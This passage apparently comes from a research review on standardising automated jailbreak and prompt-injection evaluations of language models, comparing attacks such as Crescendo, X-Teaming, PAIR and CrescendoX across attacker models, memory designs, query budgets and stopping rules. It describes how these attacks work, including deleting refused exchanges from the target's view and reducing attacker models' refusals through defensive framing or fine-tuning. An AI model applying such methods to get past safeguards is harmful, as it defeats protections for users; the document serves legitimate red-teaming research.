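An independent rerun partly addresses the concern about rebuilt attacks. *SEMA* (2026) introduces a trained attacker and compares it with the same five attacks, among others. The researchers used several attacker models. They first ran the Crescendo, Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, and the X-Teaming conversations with GPT-4o. They then replayed the attacker's messages once to the real target. The success rates on HarmBench, in percent, with GPT-4o as the target were:

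| Attack | Keyword check | HarmBench classifier | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 97.5 | 45.9 | 32.1 |
| X-Teaming | 86.8 | 42.1 | 34.6 |
| Chain of Attack | 84.3 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 48.4 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 99.4 | 9.0 | 5.1 |

ActorBreaker moves from first to last when the judge changes. Under the two stricter judges, Crescendo and X-Teaming are again clearly ahead and too close to separate. The same pair led on the AdvBench goals with all four targets in the main comparison. The only exception was Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, where Foot-in-the-Door narrowly beat X-Teaming. The two studies used different final judges and, apart from Qwen-2.5-32B in X-Teaming, different attacker models, so this is fairly good evidence that the top pair doesn't depend on one laboratory's code.

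### Swapping parts

Zhang and colleagues next tested which parts of an attack most affect its success rate. They started from Crescendo, with GPT-4o as the target and a budget of 20 exchanges, and replaced its prompt generator with each of the others in turn. They kept the best generator, then did the same for prompt refinement and flow control. Crescendo's own generator was the best, and replacing it lowered the success rate substantially. Changing refinement or flow control had smaller effects. The two strongest generators, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message after reading the target's last reply, which may be why they do well.

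The finding that prompt generation matters most is limited to the combinations and simplified parts tested. Five options for each of three parts give 125 combinations, and improving one part at a time tests at most 13 of them. The parts also had to be simplified to fit together. Chain of Attack could no longer step back a turn, and ActorBreaker had only one actor. Such a test can't measure the strength of an attack that relies on switching between conversations.

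Another experiment tested whether an attacker needs a pool of different plans. It held refinement and flow control fixed and ran two generators up to 15 times on each goal, dropping each goal once an attack succeeded. X-Teaming's generator used a new plan for each run, while Crescendo's reused the same instructions at a temperature of 1.2, so that its messages varied by chance. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming climbed more slowly and reached about the same level by the 15th. A comparison after only two or three runs would therefore have favoured Crescendo.

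The plans also added little variety. On GPT-4o, the opening messages from different X-Teaming runs were somewhat less alike than Crescendo's, with an average semantic similarity of 0.77 against 0.81. Over whole conversations, the averages were almost equal, at 0.81 for X-Teaming and 0.82 for Crescendo. Conversations that open differently seem to become more alike as they approach the same goal.

The best combination, which Zhang and colleagues call CrescendoX, joins Crescendo's generator to X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. They ran it against 21 targets with 20 exchanges, no restarts and only the five-point judge, and it beat both parent attacks on 19 of them. Some gains were large, such as 37 points over Crescendo on Qwen 3.5 Flash, but on Gemini 3 Pro it beat Crescendo by a single goal. The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where plain Crescendo did slightly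 better, by margins that could easily be chance. The researchers chose the parts on the same 159 goals they used in the final test, so the gains may be smaller on new goals, though most of the targets were new.

CrescendoX also worked against defended targets. It succeeded on 84% of goals against GPT-4o without a defence, and on 80% to 86% with three defences, including one that tracks risk across the whole conversation. On Llama-3-70B, the defences lowered its success rate from 89% to between 79% and 84%.

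### The order of the targets

The comparisons so far have been between attacks on fixed targets. The 21-target results show how much a comparison of targets depends on the attack used. Success rates for eight of the targets are listed here in percent.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.4 | 96.2 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9 | 40.3 | 63.5 |
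| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7 | 62.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8 | 3.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 28.3 | 23.3 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5 | 25.2 | 32.7 | 38.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 18.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash are almost equally vulnerable to Crescendo. They differ by four goals out of 159, well within the ±10 points expected from chance. Under CrescendoX, Qwen 3.5 Flash is 41 points more vulnerable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, again with an uncertainty of about ±10 points. A buyer who saw only the Crescendo results would miss this large difference in robustness to an attacker with a better controller.

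The order of two targets can also reverse when the attack changes. Gemini 3 Pro is 13 points more vulnerable than Grok 4.1 Fast under Crescendo, but 18 points less vulnerable under CrescendoX. Both gaps exceed the margin of error, though among 210 pairs of targets some 13-point gaps will arise by chance. *SEMA* contains a clearer reversal. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, Crescendo succeeded 45.9% of the time against GPT-4o and 34.0% against Llama-3.1-8B. Jigsaw Puzzle, which splits a request into harmless-looking fragments and asks the target to put them together, succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-4o and 32.7% against Llama-3.1-8B.

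Across all 21 targets, however, the three attacks produce similar rankings. The rank correlation is about 0.89 between the Crescendo and CrescendoX columns and about 0.87 between Crescendo and X-Teaming, where 1 means an identical order. Ministral 3 8B is the most vulnerable target under all three attacks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is the least. One fixed attacker could probably sort models into broad groups, but it could not reliably rank two models from the same group. It might also misplace a model such as Qwen 3.5 Flash, which resists Crescendo much better than it resists CrescendoX.

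A weak attacker also makes it hard to distinguish the most robust models. X-Teaming succeeded on one goal against Claude Haiku 4.5 and on five against Claude Sonnet 4.5. One success in 159 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.5%, so these results don't show which model is more robust. The proprietary models may also have been tested with their developers' filters in place, in which case their rates describe the deployed system at the time of the test.

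Changing the judge seems to affect the order of targets less than the order of attacks. *MJ* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, scores the same attack with three judges on three sets of goals. The success rates shifted, but GPT-OSS-20B remained much harder to attack than Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Mistral. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, Vicuna was, on average across attacks, the most vulnerable of three targets under every judge, even though changing the judge reversed the order of the attacks. A judge that overrates the style of reply that one attack produces will often overrate it for every target, which leaves the targets in the same order. In one exception, two judges ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Haiku in opposite orders of vulnerability to the same attack.

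## Fixing the attacker's model, prompts and memory

Zhang and colleagues used one attacker model throughout, so their results don't show how much the attacker model matters. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver varied only the attacker model in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025). They gave four reasoning models the same system prompt, the same 70 goals and ten turns per conversation, and ran each model against nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 got a reply with the maximum harm score from at least one target on 90% of the goals, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%.

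Qwen3 did badly for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. It often included its strategy in the message to the target, and it sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A different prompt, or a harness that removed the planning text, might have fixed much of this. The 13% is therefore a result for Qwen3 235B under one prompt, and a standard that names only the model would omit the prompt, which also helped produce the figure.

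DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop attacking once the target had given a harmful answer. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue, and Gemini often thanked the target. This doesn't lower the ASR if a success at any turn counts, but these conversations could count as failures under a metric like Feng and colleagues', where the final judge reads only the last reply.

### Attackers that refuse

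Many models refuse to write jailbreaks because their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests. *ATTCK-R* reports that, of the models it tried as attackers, only the Qwen-3 family complied consistently. Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attack messages for 16 to 21 of 100 goals, depending on the target. In preliminary tests, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Yet GPT-4 was the attacker in the original Crescendo study, so refusals must also depend on the prompt or the model version.

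An attacker model's refusals limit how high the ASR can go. Suppose the model attempts only 17 of 100 goals and succeeds on ten of them. The ASR is 10% if researchers count the refused goals as failures and 59% if they exclude them. The 10% figure treats attacks that never took place as attacks the target resisted. The 59% figure covers only the goals the attacker model attempted, which are probably the milder ones.

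Researchers also need a rule for when the attacker refuses mid-conversation. In Owiredu-Ashley's harness, a refusal uses up a round without any call to the target, and two in a row end the conversation. The study had 15 conversations with three targets, and all three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The wording of Gemini's own refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training, but three refusals are far too few to establish this. If it did, the same attacker configuration would attack some targets less often than others, making those targets look more robust.

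A system prompt or fine-tuning can make the attacker model refuse less often. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a system prompt that presents the attacker's task as a defensive security test in a sandbox. Owiredu-Ashley instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on about 10,700 examples of attacks. In early runs of 30 turns, the fine-tuned model began to abandon its goal and compliment the target on its insights after about 15 turns, because it had been trained on single messages rather than conversations. Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and told the attacker not to mirror the target's tone. The training examples came from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which also supplied the test goals, so this attacker may do worse on goals from elsewhere.

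### Versions and sampling settings

*ATTCK-R* concludes from its search for an attacker that reproducible testing currently depends on whether a compliant model happens to be available. If the attacker runs through a company's API, the company can retrain it to refuse, change it without changing its name, or withdraw it. If the company withdraws it, nobody can run the reference attacker on a new target, and the old results lose most of their value for comparison.

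Open weights avoid this problem, since anyone can keep a copy and check that it is the right one. They are the better basis for a standard, even though a frozen attacker will fall behind newer targets. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Numerical precision and the software used to run the weights can also affect the output, so a full specification must include both.

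The sampling settings include the temperature, the maximum length of a message, and top-p, which restricts the model to its more probable next words. If a researcher leaves one of these unset, the attacker runs with a default value. Nguyen and colleagues note that Ollama, a program for running open models, defaults to a temperature of 0.8. If Zhang and colleagues had chosen a much lower temperature, Crescendo's repeated runs would probably have been more alike and might have succeeded on fewer goals.

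A reference attacker can produce different conversations on each run even when every setting is fixed. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reject, Remember, Retry* that a fixed random seed does not guarantee the same output from an API. A laboratory that reruns the attacker should expect a similar success rate, but different messages and some different successes. It needs several runs to determine how close the success rates should be to count as a match.

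### One template out of three

PAIR, an attack that refines a single prompt over several steps, comes with three system prompts for the attacker, one each for role-play, logical appeal and authority endorsement. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested all three on 100 HarmBench goals, with Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker and one, two or three rounds of refinement. The success rates against Mistral-7B were as follows.

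| Template | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

A paper that reported only the best of these nine configurations would give PAIR's success rate as 69%. Maple and colleagues propose two measures to report beside it. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and the mean ASR, as a share of the best:

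$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

The VSM is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. The nine rates in the table average 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7)/69 = 0.425.

Union Coverage (UC) is the share of goals on which at least one configuration succeeds. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of goals, $\mathcal{V}$ the set of configurations and $\mathcal{S}(v)$ the goals on which configuration $v$ succeeds, then

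$$\mathrm{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\mathcal{S}(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|}.$$

Here the best configuration succeeded on 69 goals, the others succeeded on another 19, and none succeeded on the remaining 12, which gives a UC of 88%. For a second target, Qwen3-0.6B, the best ASR was 75%, the mean ASR was 51.6%, the VSM was 0.312 and the UC was 93%.

The nine configurations differ in both template and number of rounds, and the rounds account for most of the variation. With the number of rounds fixed at three, the mean is 59% and the VSM falls to (69 − 59)/69 = 0.145. On Qwen3-0.6B, the VSM falls to 0.11. The choice of template matters, but much less than a VSM of 0.425 suggests.

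The VSM also depends on which configurations the researchers include, and adding settings that don't work can raise it. Maple and colleagues' other example is bijection learning, which teaches the target a cipher and then sends the request in it. They tried 36 settings on Mistral-7B and got a best ASR of 81%, a mean of 15.9% and a VSM of 0.80. The best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was in plain English. Most of the others scrambled half the alphabet or more and nearly always failed. If we keep only the six settings with unchanged letters, the mean rises to 65.7% and the VSM falls to 0.19.

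UC has a different weakness because its union of three templates, with three rounds each, can send nine queries per goal, while one template sends three. Maple and colleagues take the jump from 69% to 88% as evidence that the templates work on different goals, but extra attempts would also produce a jump. If the templates succeeded independently of one another, the union would have reached about 93%. The real figure is lower, so the templates tend to succeed on the same goals. Running the authority template three times would have been a useful control, especially since Crescendo's repeated runs from one set of instructions eventually did as well as X-Teaming's pool of plans.

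These results are fairly reassuring about using a single template in a reference attacker. The authority template was the most effective at every number of rounds on both targets, so choosing it would not have favoured either. Qwen3-0.6B was also more vulnerable than Mistral-7B in all nine configurations, by 6 to 9 points at three rounds. Any template would therefore have ranked the two targets the same way, although two targets are a small test. A single template is much less suitable for identifying which goals a model is safe on. Of the 31 goals on which the best configuration failed, 19 were achieved with another configuration.

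### Nine pairings of attacker and target

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) varies the attacker model, the harness and the memory. It studies prompt injection, in which the target has an ordinary job and the attacker controls part of the material the target works on. In one of its 21 scenarios, the target decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker writes the rebuttal to try to get a rejected paper accepted. Code checks the target's output, so there is no judge model.

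The attacker has up to 15 rounds. In each round, it receives its earlier attempts, the target's replies and feedback from the check, while the target starts a new conversation. The design is therefore closer to PAIR, and its rounds are not turns in the sense used for Crescendo.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as target. Jain and colleagues ran five attacks per scenario for each of the nine pairings, 945 in total, and call each attack a battle.

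| Attacker | Opus as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini as target | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Gemini | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% | 12.1% |
| All attackers | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The success rate varied slightly more with the attacker than with the target. The attacker also affected how the targets compared. GPT-5.4 and Gemini look equally vulnerable when GPT-5.4 attacks, but Gemini looks more than three times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 when Gemini attacks. The attacker's effect is clearest in the conference-paper scenario. In a repeat with 20 attacks per pairing, Gemini as the target accepted the paper in 15 attacks by Gemini, 11 by Opus and none by GPT-5.4. A laboratory that used only GPT-5.4 as its attacker would have missed this weakness.

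When Jain and colleagues rescored the same attacks as if they had ended after the first round, the success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By round 15 it had reached the 7.9% to 16.8% in the table's bottom row and was still rising. Their earlier abstract gives 8.3% to 19.0%. The difference is 13 attacks, the same as the number that the live check had stopped on an event that the revised criterion doesn't count.

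Five attacks per scenario and pairing are very few, since a true success rate as high as 43% is compatible with no successes in five. In a scenario where the attacker poses as a game master to get free goods, Opus failed in all five attacks on Gemini but succeeded in ten out of 15 in a follow-up experiment. Chance would rarely produce such a wide gap in a single scenario, but is more likely to produce one somewhere among so many scenarios. One of the models may also have changed between the experiments. Nobody can check, because the records don't show which revisions of the models responded, and this is a good argument against building a standard on APIs.

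Naming the model is not enough to describe an attacker, because the harness can also make a large difference to the success rate. In an open competition organised by Jain and colleagues, participants submitted 21 attacker harnesses, which all ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b against targets that used the same model. The best and worst harnesses differed in success rate by 23.3 percentage points. That figure excludes attacks in which the target's harness crashed or timed out, but the gap stayed between 18 and 24 points under other rules for scoring and exclusion. The harnesses differed in their prompts, record-keeping and output handling all at once, so the competition doesn't show which of these was responsible.

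### What each side remembers

Memory is part of the harness, and its effect has been tested in controlled experiments. Novikova and colleagues built an attack, R³, that relies on the attacker and the target remembering different things. When a message fails to raise the judge's risk score, the harness removes the exchange from the target's conversation, much as Crescendo does with refusals. A second model keeps a short summary for the attacker of what has been tried and why it failed. The researchers then removed these features in turn. The success rates are for five runs per goal, with at most 20 target queries per run.

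| Failed exchange removed from target's conversation | What the attacker keeps | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Short summary, including failures | 51.1% |
| Yes | Conversation, plus the judge's reasons for failures | 48.3% |
| Yes | Conversation, with failures removed | 36.1% |
| No | Short summary, including failures | 35.6% |

Removing failed exchanges from the target's view helped only if they stayed in the attacker's memory. Otherwise, the attacker probably repeated prompts that had already failed. Each figure averages the results from two sets of goals, one of 15 and one of about 90, so a single goal in the smaller set moves it by more than three points. The gap between the top two rows therefore means little, but the drop of at least 12 points to the rows below is harder to dismiss.

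Novikova and colleagues also argue that memory matters more than the size of the attacker model. On HarmBench goals with GPT-4o as the target, R³ scored 36.7% with the smaller of two Mistral models, while the best of three older attacks scored 15.6% with the larger one. This evidence is weaker because R³ also differs from those attacks in its prompts and rules. Crescendo, one of the three, succeeded on only 6.7% of the goals even with five runs. Other studies report far higher success rates for Crescendo on the same benchmark and target. The judge may explain some of that difference, but the use of a 2024 Mistral model as the attacker is an obvious possible cause.

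Jain and colleagues tested the attacker's memory more directly. In three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 attacks, while attackers without that history succeeded in none of 36, despite also having 15 attempts. Repeated attempts alone therefore probably don't explain the rise over 15 rounds in the main experiment. Opus achieved 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 the other two, which suggests that some models use memory much better than others. This remains tentative because there were only three attacks for each combination of models and scenario.

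Another experiment, with Opus as the attacker, varied whether the target remembered the conversation or started fresh. The attacker's instructions described one kind of target or the other, and the researchers tried both sets of instructions on both kinds of target, with 54 attacks each.

| Attacker's instructions describe | Target starts fresh | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A target that starts fresh | 57.4% | 31.5% |
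| A target that remembers | 3.7% | 14.8% |

In the first row, giving the target a memory cut the success rate by 26 points, which seems to contradict the idea that multi-turn attacks weaken the target's resistance as the conversation grows. But a target with memory also sees the failed attempts, which R³ and Crescendo delete. Memory may therefore help attackers who can edit the conversation, while making attacks less successful for everyone else.

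The instructions had an even larger effect. Against the target with a memory, the instructions written for that situation did worse than the ones that described it wrongly. In the second row, the memory effect is also reversed, although the difference between two successes and eight could be chance. A standard can't choose the best prompts and the best memory setting separately, because the effect of one depends on the other.

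Some attackers also carry memory from one goal to the next. *ATTCK-R* keeps a library of tactics, adds to it after each run, and records which tactics suit which kinds of goal. In its ablations, the library contributed more to the success rate than any other component. The attacker therefore reaches the last goal having learned from all the earlier ones, and two laboratories that ordered the goals differently would be running different attackers by the end. A reference attacker could still use such a library, but every laboratory would have to start each goal from the same frozen copy.

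### Replaying recorded attacks

A simpler standard could replace the live attacker with recorded messages that successfully attacked some model. Every laboratory would send these messages to its own targets, without having to handle an attacker model's refusals or worry that the model might become unavailable.

Jain and colleagues tested how well this works by replaying the messages from 62 successful attacks, three times on each of the three targets. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time on the target that the attack had originally jailbroken and 11.8% of the time on the other two.

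The first figure shows how much a single success depends on chance, since a third of the replays failed with identical messages on nominally the same model. The second shows that recorded attacks mostly exploit weaknesses of the model they were recorded on. Transfer was also very uneven. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials on Gemini, while those that had worked on Gemini succeeded in only 6 of 114 on GPT-5.4. Testing with a set of recorded attacks would make the models they were recorded on look less robust than the others.

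Given these results, the *SEMA* comparison probably understates how well attacks that depend on reacting to the target work, because it ran the older attacks against stand-in targets and replayed the messages to the real ones. Recorded messages are still useful for checking whether a developer has fixed a known weakness, but they can't replace an attacker that adapts.

### One attacker model or several

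A standard could name one attacker model or a small fixed panel. Jain and colleagues' pooling result is weaker evidence for a panel than it appears. For each target, their three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. But the pooled attackers had three times the budget, and an input counted as distinct unless its text was an exact duplicate. The pooled total is the sum of the three attackers' successes. Running the best attacker three times as often would presumably have produced about three times as many distinct inputs, more than the panel found.

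The number of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded at least once is a better guide to what a panel adds. Readers can calculate it from the published counts for each pairing.

| Target | Distinct inputs, best attacker | Distinct inputs, all three | Scenarios, best attacker | Scenarios, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 15 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini | 24 | 53 | 9 | 12 |

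By this count, the panel, using triple the budget, added no scenarios against Opus, one against GPT-5.4 and three against Gemini. Hagendorff and colleagues' results are similar. Their four attackers together reached the maximum harm score on 68 of the 70 goals, and DeepSeek-R1 alone did so on 63.

The better argument for a panel is that nobody knows in advance which attacker will be the best, or where it will do badly. Someone who had chosen only Qwen3 235B from Hagendorff and colleagues' four attackers would have concluded that the targets were very safe. With GPT-5.4 as the only attacker, Gemini would have seemed safe in the conference-paper scenario. A second attacker from another developer would have exposed both mistakes. A panel also remains useful if one attacker becomes unavailable, because the others still allow new results to be compared with old ones.

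However, each extra attacker adds to the cost of the evaluation and needs a prompt and harness that someone has tested with that model. A pooled success rate would also be a poor headline figure, because it rises with the number of attackers and depends on which ones are used.

On this evidence, the most sensible standard is two or three open-weight attackers from different developers, each with its own full budget and its own reported success rate. One of them could be the default for studies that can run only one. When the default becomes too weak to be useful, researchers should run it and its successor on the same targets before replacing it, so that they can tell how much of a change in scores comes from the new attacker.

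## Fixing the budget and the stopping rule

A standard that fixes an attacker's model, prompt and memory must also set a budget for how long it can try, a unit for that budget, and a rule for when to stop. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller budget more than halved one attack's success rate but barely changed another's, so laboratories that run the same attacker with different budgets can't compare their results.

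### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it limits | What it leaves uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Length of the conversation the target sees | Withdrawn messages, restarts, side queries |
| Restarts | Number of conversations per goal | Length of each conversation and retries within it |
| Target queries | Every call to the target, kept or discarded | Attacker and judge calls, length of the messages |
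| Tokens | Amount of text the models read and write | Size of the models, gradient calculations |
| Computation | Arithmetic done by all the models | Nothing in principle, but outsiders can't measure it for a model behind an API |
| Money | The total bill | Changes in price, hardware the laboratory already owns |

Target queries are the most practical unit for comparing models. Anyone can count them, even for a model behind an API, and a provider can limit them. But they can hide very large differences in effort. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps with 512 candidate strings per step, or up to 128,000 candidates per goal. GCG then generated one response for the judge, so if we count only responses, it used the same budget as a single prompt.

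Queries also differ in length, because the target rereads the whole conversation on every turn. If each message has $q$ tokens and each reply has $r$, a conversation of $T$ turns makes the target read

$$Tq + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}(q+r)$$

tokens. With 100-token messages and 500-token replies, five turns come to 6,500 tokens of reading, while five separate prompts come to 500. A budget of five target queries treats the two as equal.

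The harness also has to count calls by role. In Nguyen and colleagues' rewriting attack, the target model answers the prompts, rewrites them, and checks its own answers for refusals. Their limit of 25 responses covers only the answers, so a provider that counted every call to the model would get a much higher number.

### Three conventions from 2026

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows each attack up to 30 calls to the target model per goal and stops it at the first reply that GPT-4o gives the top score. Calls to the attacker model and the judge don't count towards the limit, but the paper reports them separately as averages per goal.

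| Attack | Attacker calls | Judge calls | Safety-filter calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 7.6 | 10.6 | none |
| PAIR | 19.5 | 19.9 | none |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 46.5 | 21.8 | none |
| ReNeLLM | 81.8 | 16.2 | 80.0 |
| TAP | 101.8 | 14.4 | none |

Under the same nominal budget, TAP made 13 times as many attacker calls as JailbreakSkill, partly because TAP uses a model to prune its tree of prompts. The extra calls cost little in this study because the attacker was a small open model, but they would matter more with an expensive attacker.

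Wen and colleagues also report the average number of target calls per goal, using the calls up to the first success for a successful goal and the full budget for a failed one. This average therefore depends on both how quickly and how often an attack succeeds. Against GPT-5.4 on AdvBench, with a limit of ten calls, TAP averaged 9.01 calls and JailbreakSkill 9.12. On successful goals alone, TAP averaged about 5 calls and JailbreakSkill about 3.7. TAP had the lower overall average only because it succeeded more often, on 19.6% of goals against 13.9%.

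*Break Me If You Can* (2026) instead counts calls "per successful jailbreak", including calls to the attacker model but not to the judges. That could mean the average number of calls in successful attempts, or the total number of calls divided by the number of successes. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 goals after three calls each and spends 30 calls on each of the other 90. The first measure gives 3 calls, while the second gives 273, because the attack made 2,730 calls in total. Wen and colleagues' method would give 27.3.

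*Not All Turns Matter* limits multi-turn attacks to one conversation of at most five turns, with one extra backtrack for Crescendo. This limit is easy to understand, but it excludes the queries used to train the paper's own attacker, which learned by reinforcement learning from conversations with the target. Training ran for 130 steps, with four goals per step and eight conversations per goal, for a total of 4,160 conversations, or up to 20,800 target queries. Spread over the 414 test goals, that is up to 50 queries per goal, ten times the limit at test time. These figures exclude a pilot run on each target and the extra replies that the researchers generated to find out which turns had helped.

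Whether the budget should include training depends on the threat model, since a real attacker could train once and then attack thousands of times. The more serious problem for comparing targets is that an attacker can succeed more often against the model it was trained on. An attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 56% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, while one trained on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 80%.

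The third convention is to run attacks with large budgets, then score the saved runs at smaller cutoffs. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnose Before You Refine* for three older attacks and their own, JSB, which runs six searches in parallel and switches strategy when one stalls. They worked out what each attack would have achieved with 5, 10, 20 or 40 target queries. If an attack had already stopped by its own rule, they kept the prompt it had chosen. Otherwise, they took the prompt that the attack's in-loop judge had scored highest so far. Separate final judges then scored the target's reply to that prompt.

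One long run gives four results this way, and together they are more informative than any one alone. Against five open models, JSB's average success rate rose only from 84.4% with ten queries to 86.8% with 40. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, it rose from 19% to 31%. So a ten-query limit would come close to measuring what this attack can do against the weaker models, but not against the strongest.

Some attacks also benefit more than others from extra queries. In Wen and colleagues' experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.6, AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects successful strategies and reuses them, scored 10.3% on HarmBench with ten calls, compared with 38.5% for JailbreakSkill. With 30 calls, AutoDAN-Turbo led by 51.8% to 48.0%. The order also changed on AdvBench.

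Cutting a run short can still be unfair to an attack configured for a longer one. Tan and colleagues set TAP to create four branches from each prompt and keep up to ten at each level, so ten queries would barely get it past the second level. Wen and colleagues created three branches from each prompt and kept three at each level, which suits a small budget better.

### One attack under all three

Suppose an invented attack plans five turns per conversation and can restart twice. On one goal it has the following history.

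| Conversation | Turns | Retries | Target queries | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 5 | 19 |

The in-loop judge scores replies from 1 to 5. It gives the seventh reply a 4 and the nineteenth a 5, which ends the attack. By then, the attacker model has written three plans and 19 messages, and the in-loop judge has scored 19 replies. We assume for now that the final judge also counts only the nineteenth reply as a success.

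| Convention | Result |
|---|---|
| At most 30 target calls | Success after 19 calls |
| One attempt of at most five turns | Failure |
| Saved run cut at 5 or 10 queries | Failure |
| Saved run cut at 20 or 40 queries | Success |

None of the three limits covers the 41 calls to the attacker and the judge. With the saved run, a larger budget can make the result worse. If the final judge accepted the seventh reply but rejected the nineteenth, the attack would succeed with 10 queries and fail with 20, because with 20 it would submit the nineteenth reply instead of the seventh.

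Saved runs are the best basis for a reference attacker, because other researchers can use a full log to calculate results for smaller limits. They can read the 30-call result off a 40-query run and the five-turn result off the first conversation. If a paper reports only the five-turn result, they can't work out what the second and third conversations would have added. The attacker should search in the same order whatever the limit, so that a long run cut off at a lower limit matches a run given that limit from the start.

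### Why one famous reversal is not only about budget

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of rewriting and DeepInception shows how easily a change in the number of attempts can be confused with a change in how an attack uses them. The results on Vicuna were:

| Attack | Original setup | Revised setup |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 revisions: 64% | 1 search of up to 5 revisions: 16% |
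| DeepInception | 1 response: 32% | 5 responses: 66% |

Cutting rewriting from five searches to one removed four starting points as well as up to 20 responses. Each revision builds on the one before, so a search that starts badly may never recover. If each of five independent searches succeeded 16% of the time, together they would succeed on at most $1-0.84^5 = 58\%$ of goals on average. With a sample of 50 goals, the observed 64% is close to that. Five fresh starts could therefore account for the original result, but we can't tell from this experiment whether one search with 25 revisions would have done as well.

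The two setups also differ in how they divide responses between the attacks. The original allowed rewriting up to 25 responses and DeepInception only one, while the revised setup allowed each up to five. DeepInception scored 66% with five responses and would presumably do at least as well with 25, so it might lead at both budgets if the two attacks had equal numbers of responses. Rewriting's original lead may simply have come from its extra responses.

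Even the revised setup equalises only the number of responses to the attack prompts, because rewriting also needs calls to write and check those prompts. A cleaner experiment would give both rewriting and DeepInception five responses and then 25. Rewriting would run as one search of five revisions and as five searches of one, then as one search of 25 and as five searches of five. This would separate the effect of the number of responses from the effect of how they are divided into searches.

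### What the stopping rule decides

Most attacks stop as soon as their in-loop judge reports a success. This saves queries, but the judge's verdicts determine which replies are available to score later.

Tan and colleagues measured this trade-off. JSB's in-loop judge model, Jev, returns probabilities instead of a written verdict. JSB multiplies the probability that the reply engages with the request by a score for how specific the reply is, and stops when the product passes a threshold. The table gives the average over five open models.

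| Stopping threshold | Target queries per goal | Success rate by the HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 83.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.9 | 87.8% |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 90.6% |
| 0.9 | 22.3 | No further gain |

With a threshold of 0.5, the attack sometimes stopped on a reply that the final judge rejected, even though it could have found a better one. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increased the success rate by seven points but nearly doubled the number of queries. Raising it again to 0.9 added nine more queries per goal and didn't improve the success rate. A lenient in-loop judge can therefore lower the reported success rate when a stricter judge scores the final reply.

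The researchers ran the attack only at a threshold of 0.9 and worked out from the log where it would have stopped at lower thresholds. A run that stopped at 0.5 can't be used to work out results for higher thresholds, because its log doesn't show what would have happened next. A reference attacker should therefore use a strict stopping threshold when it makes its logs.

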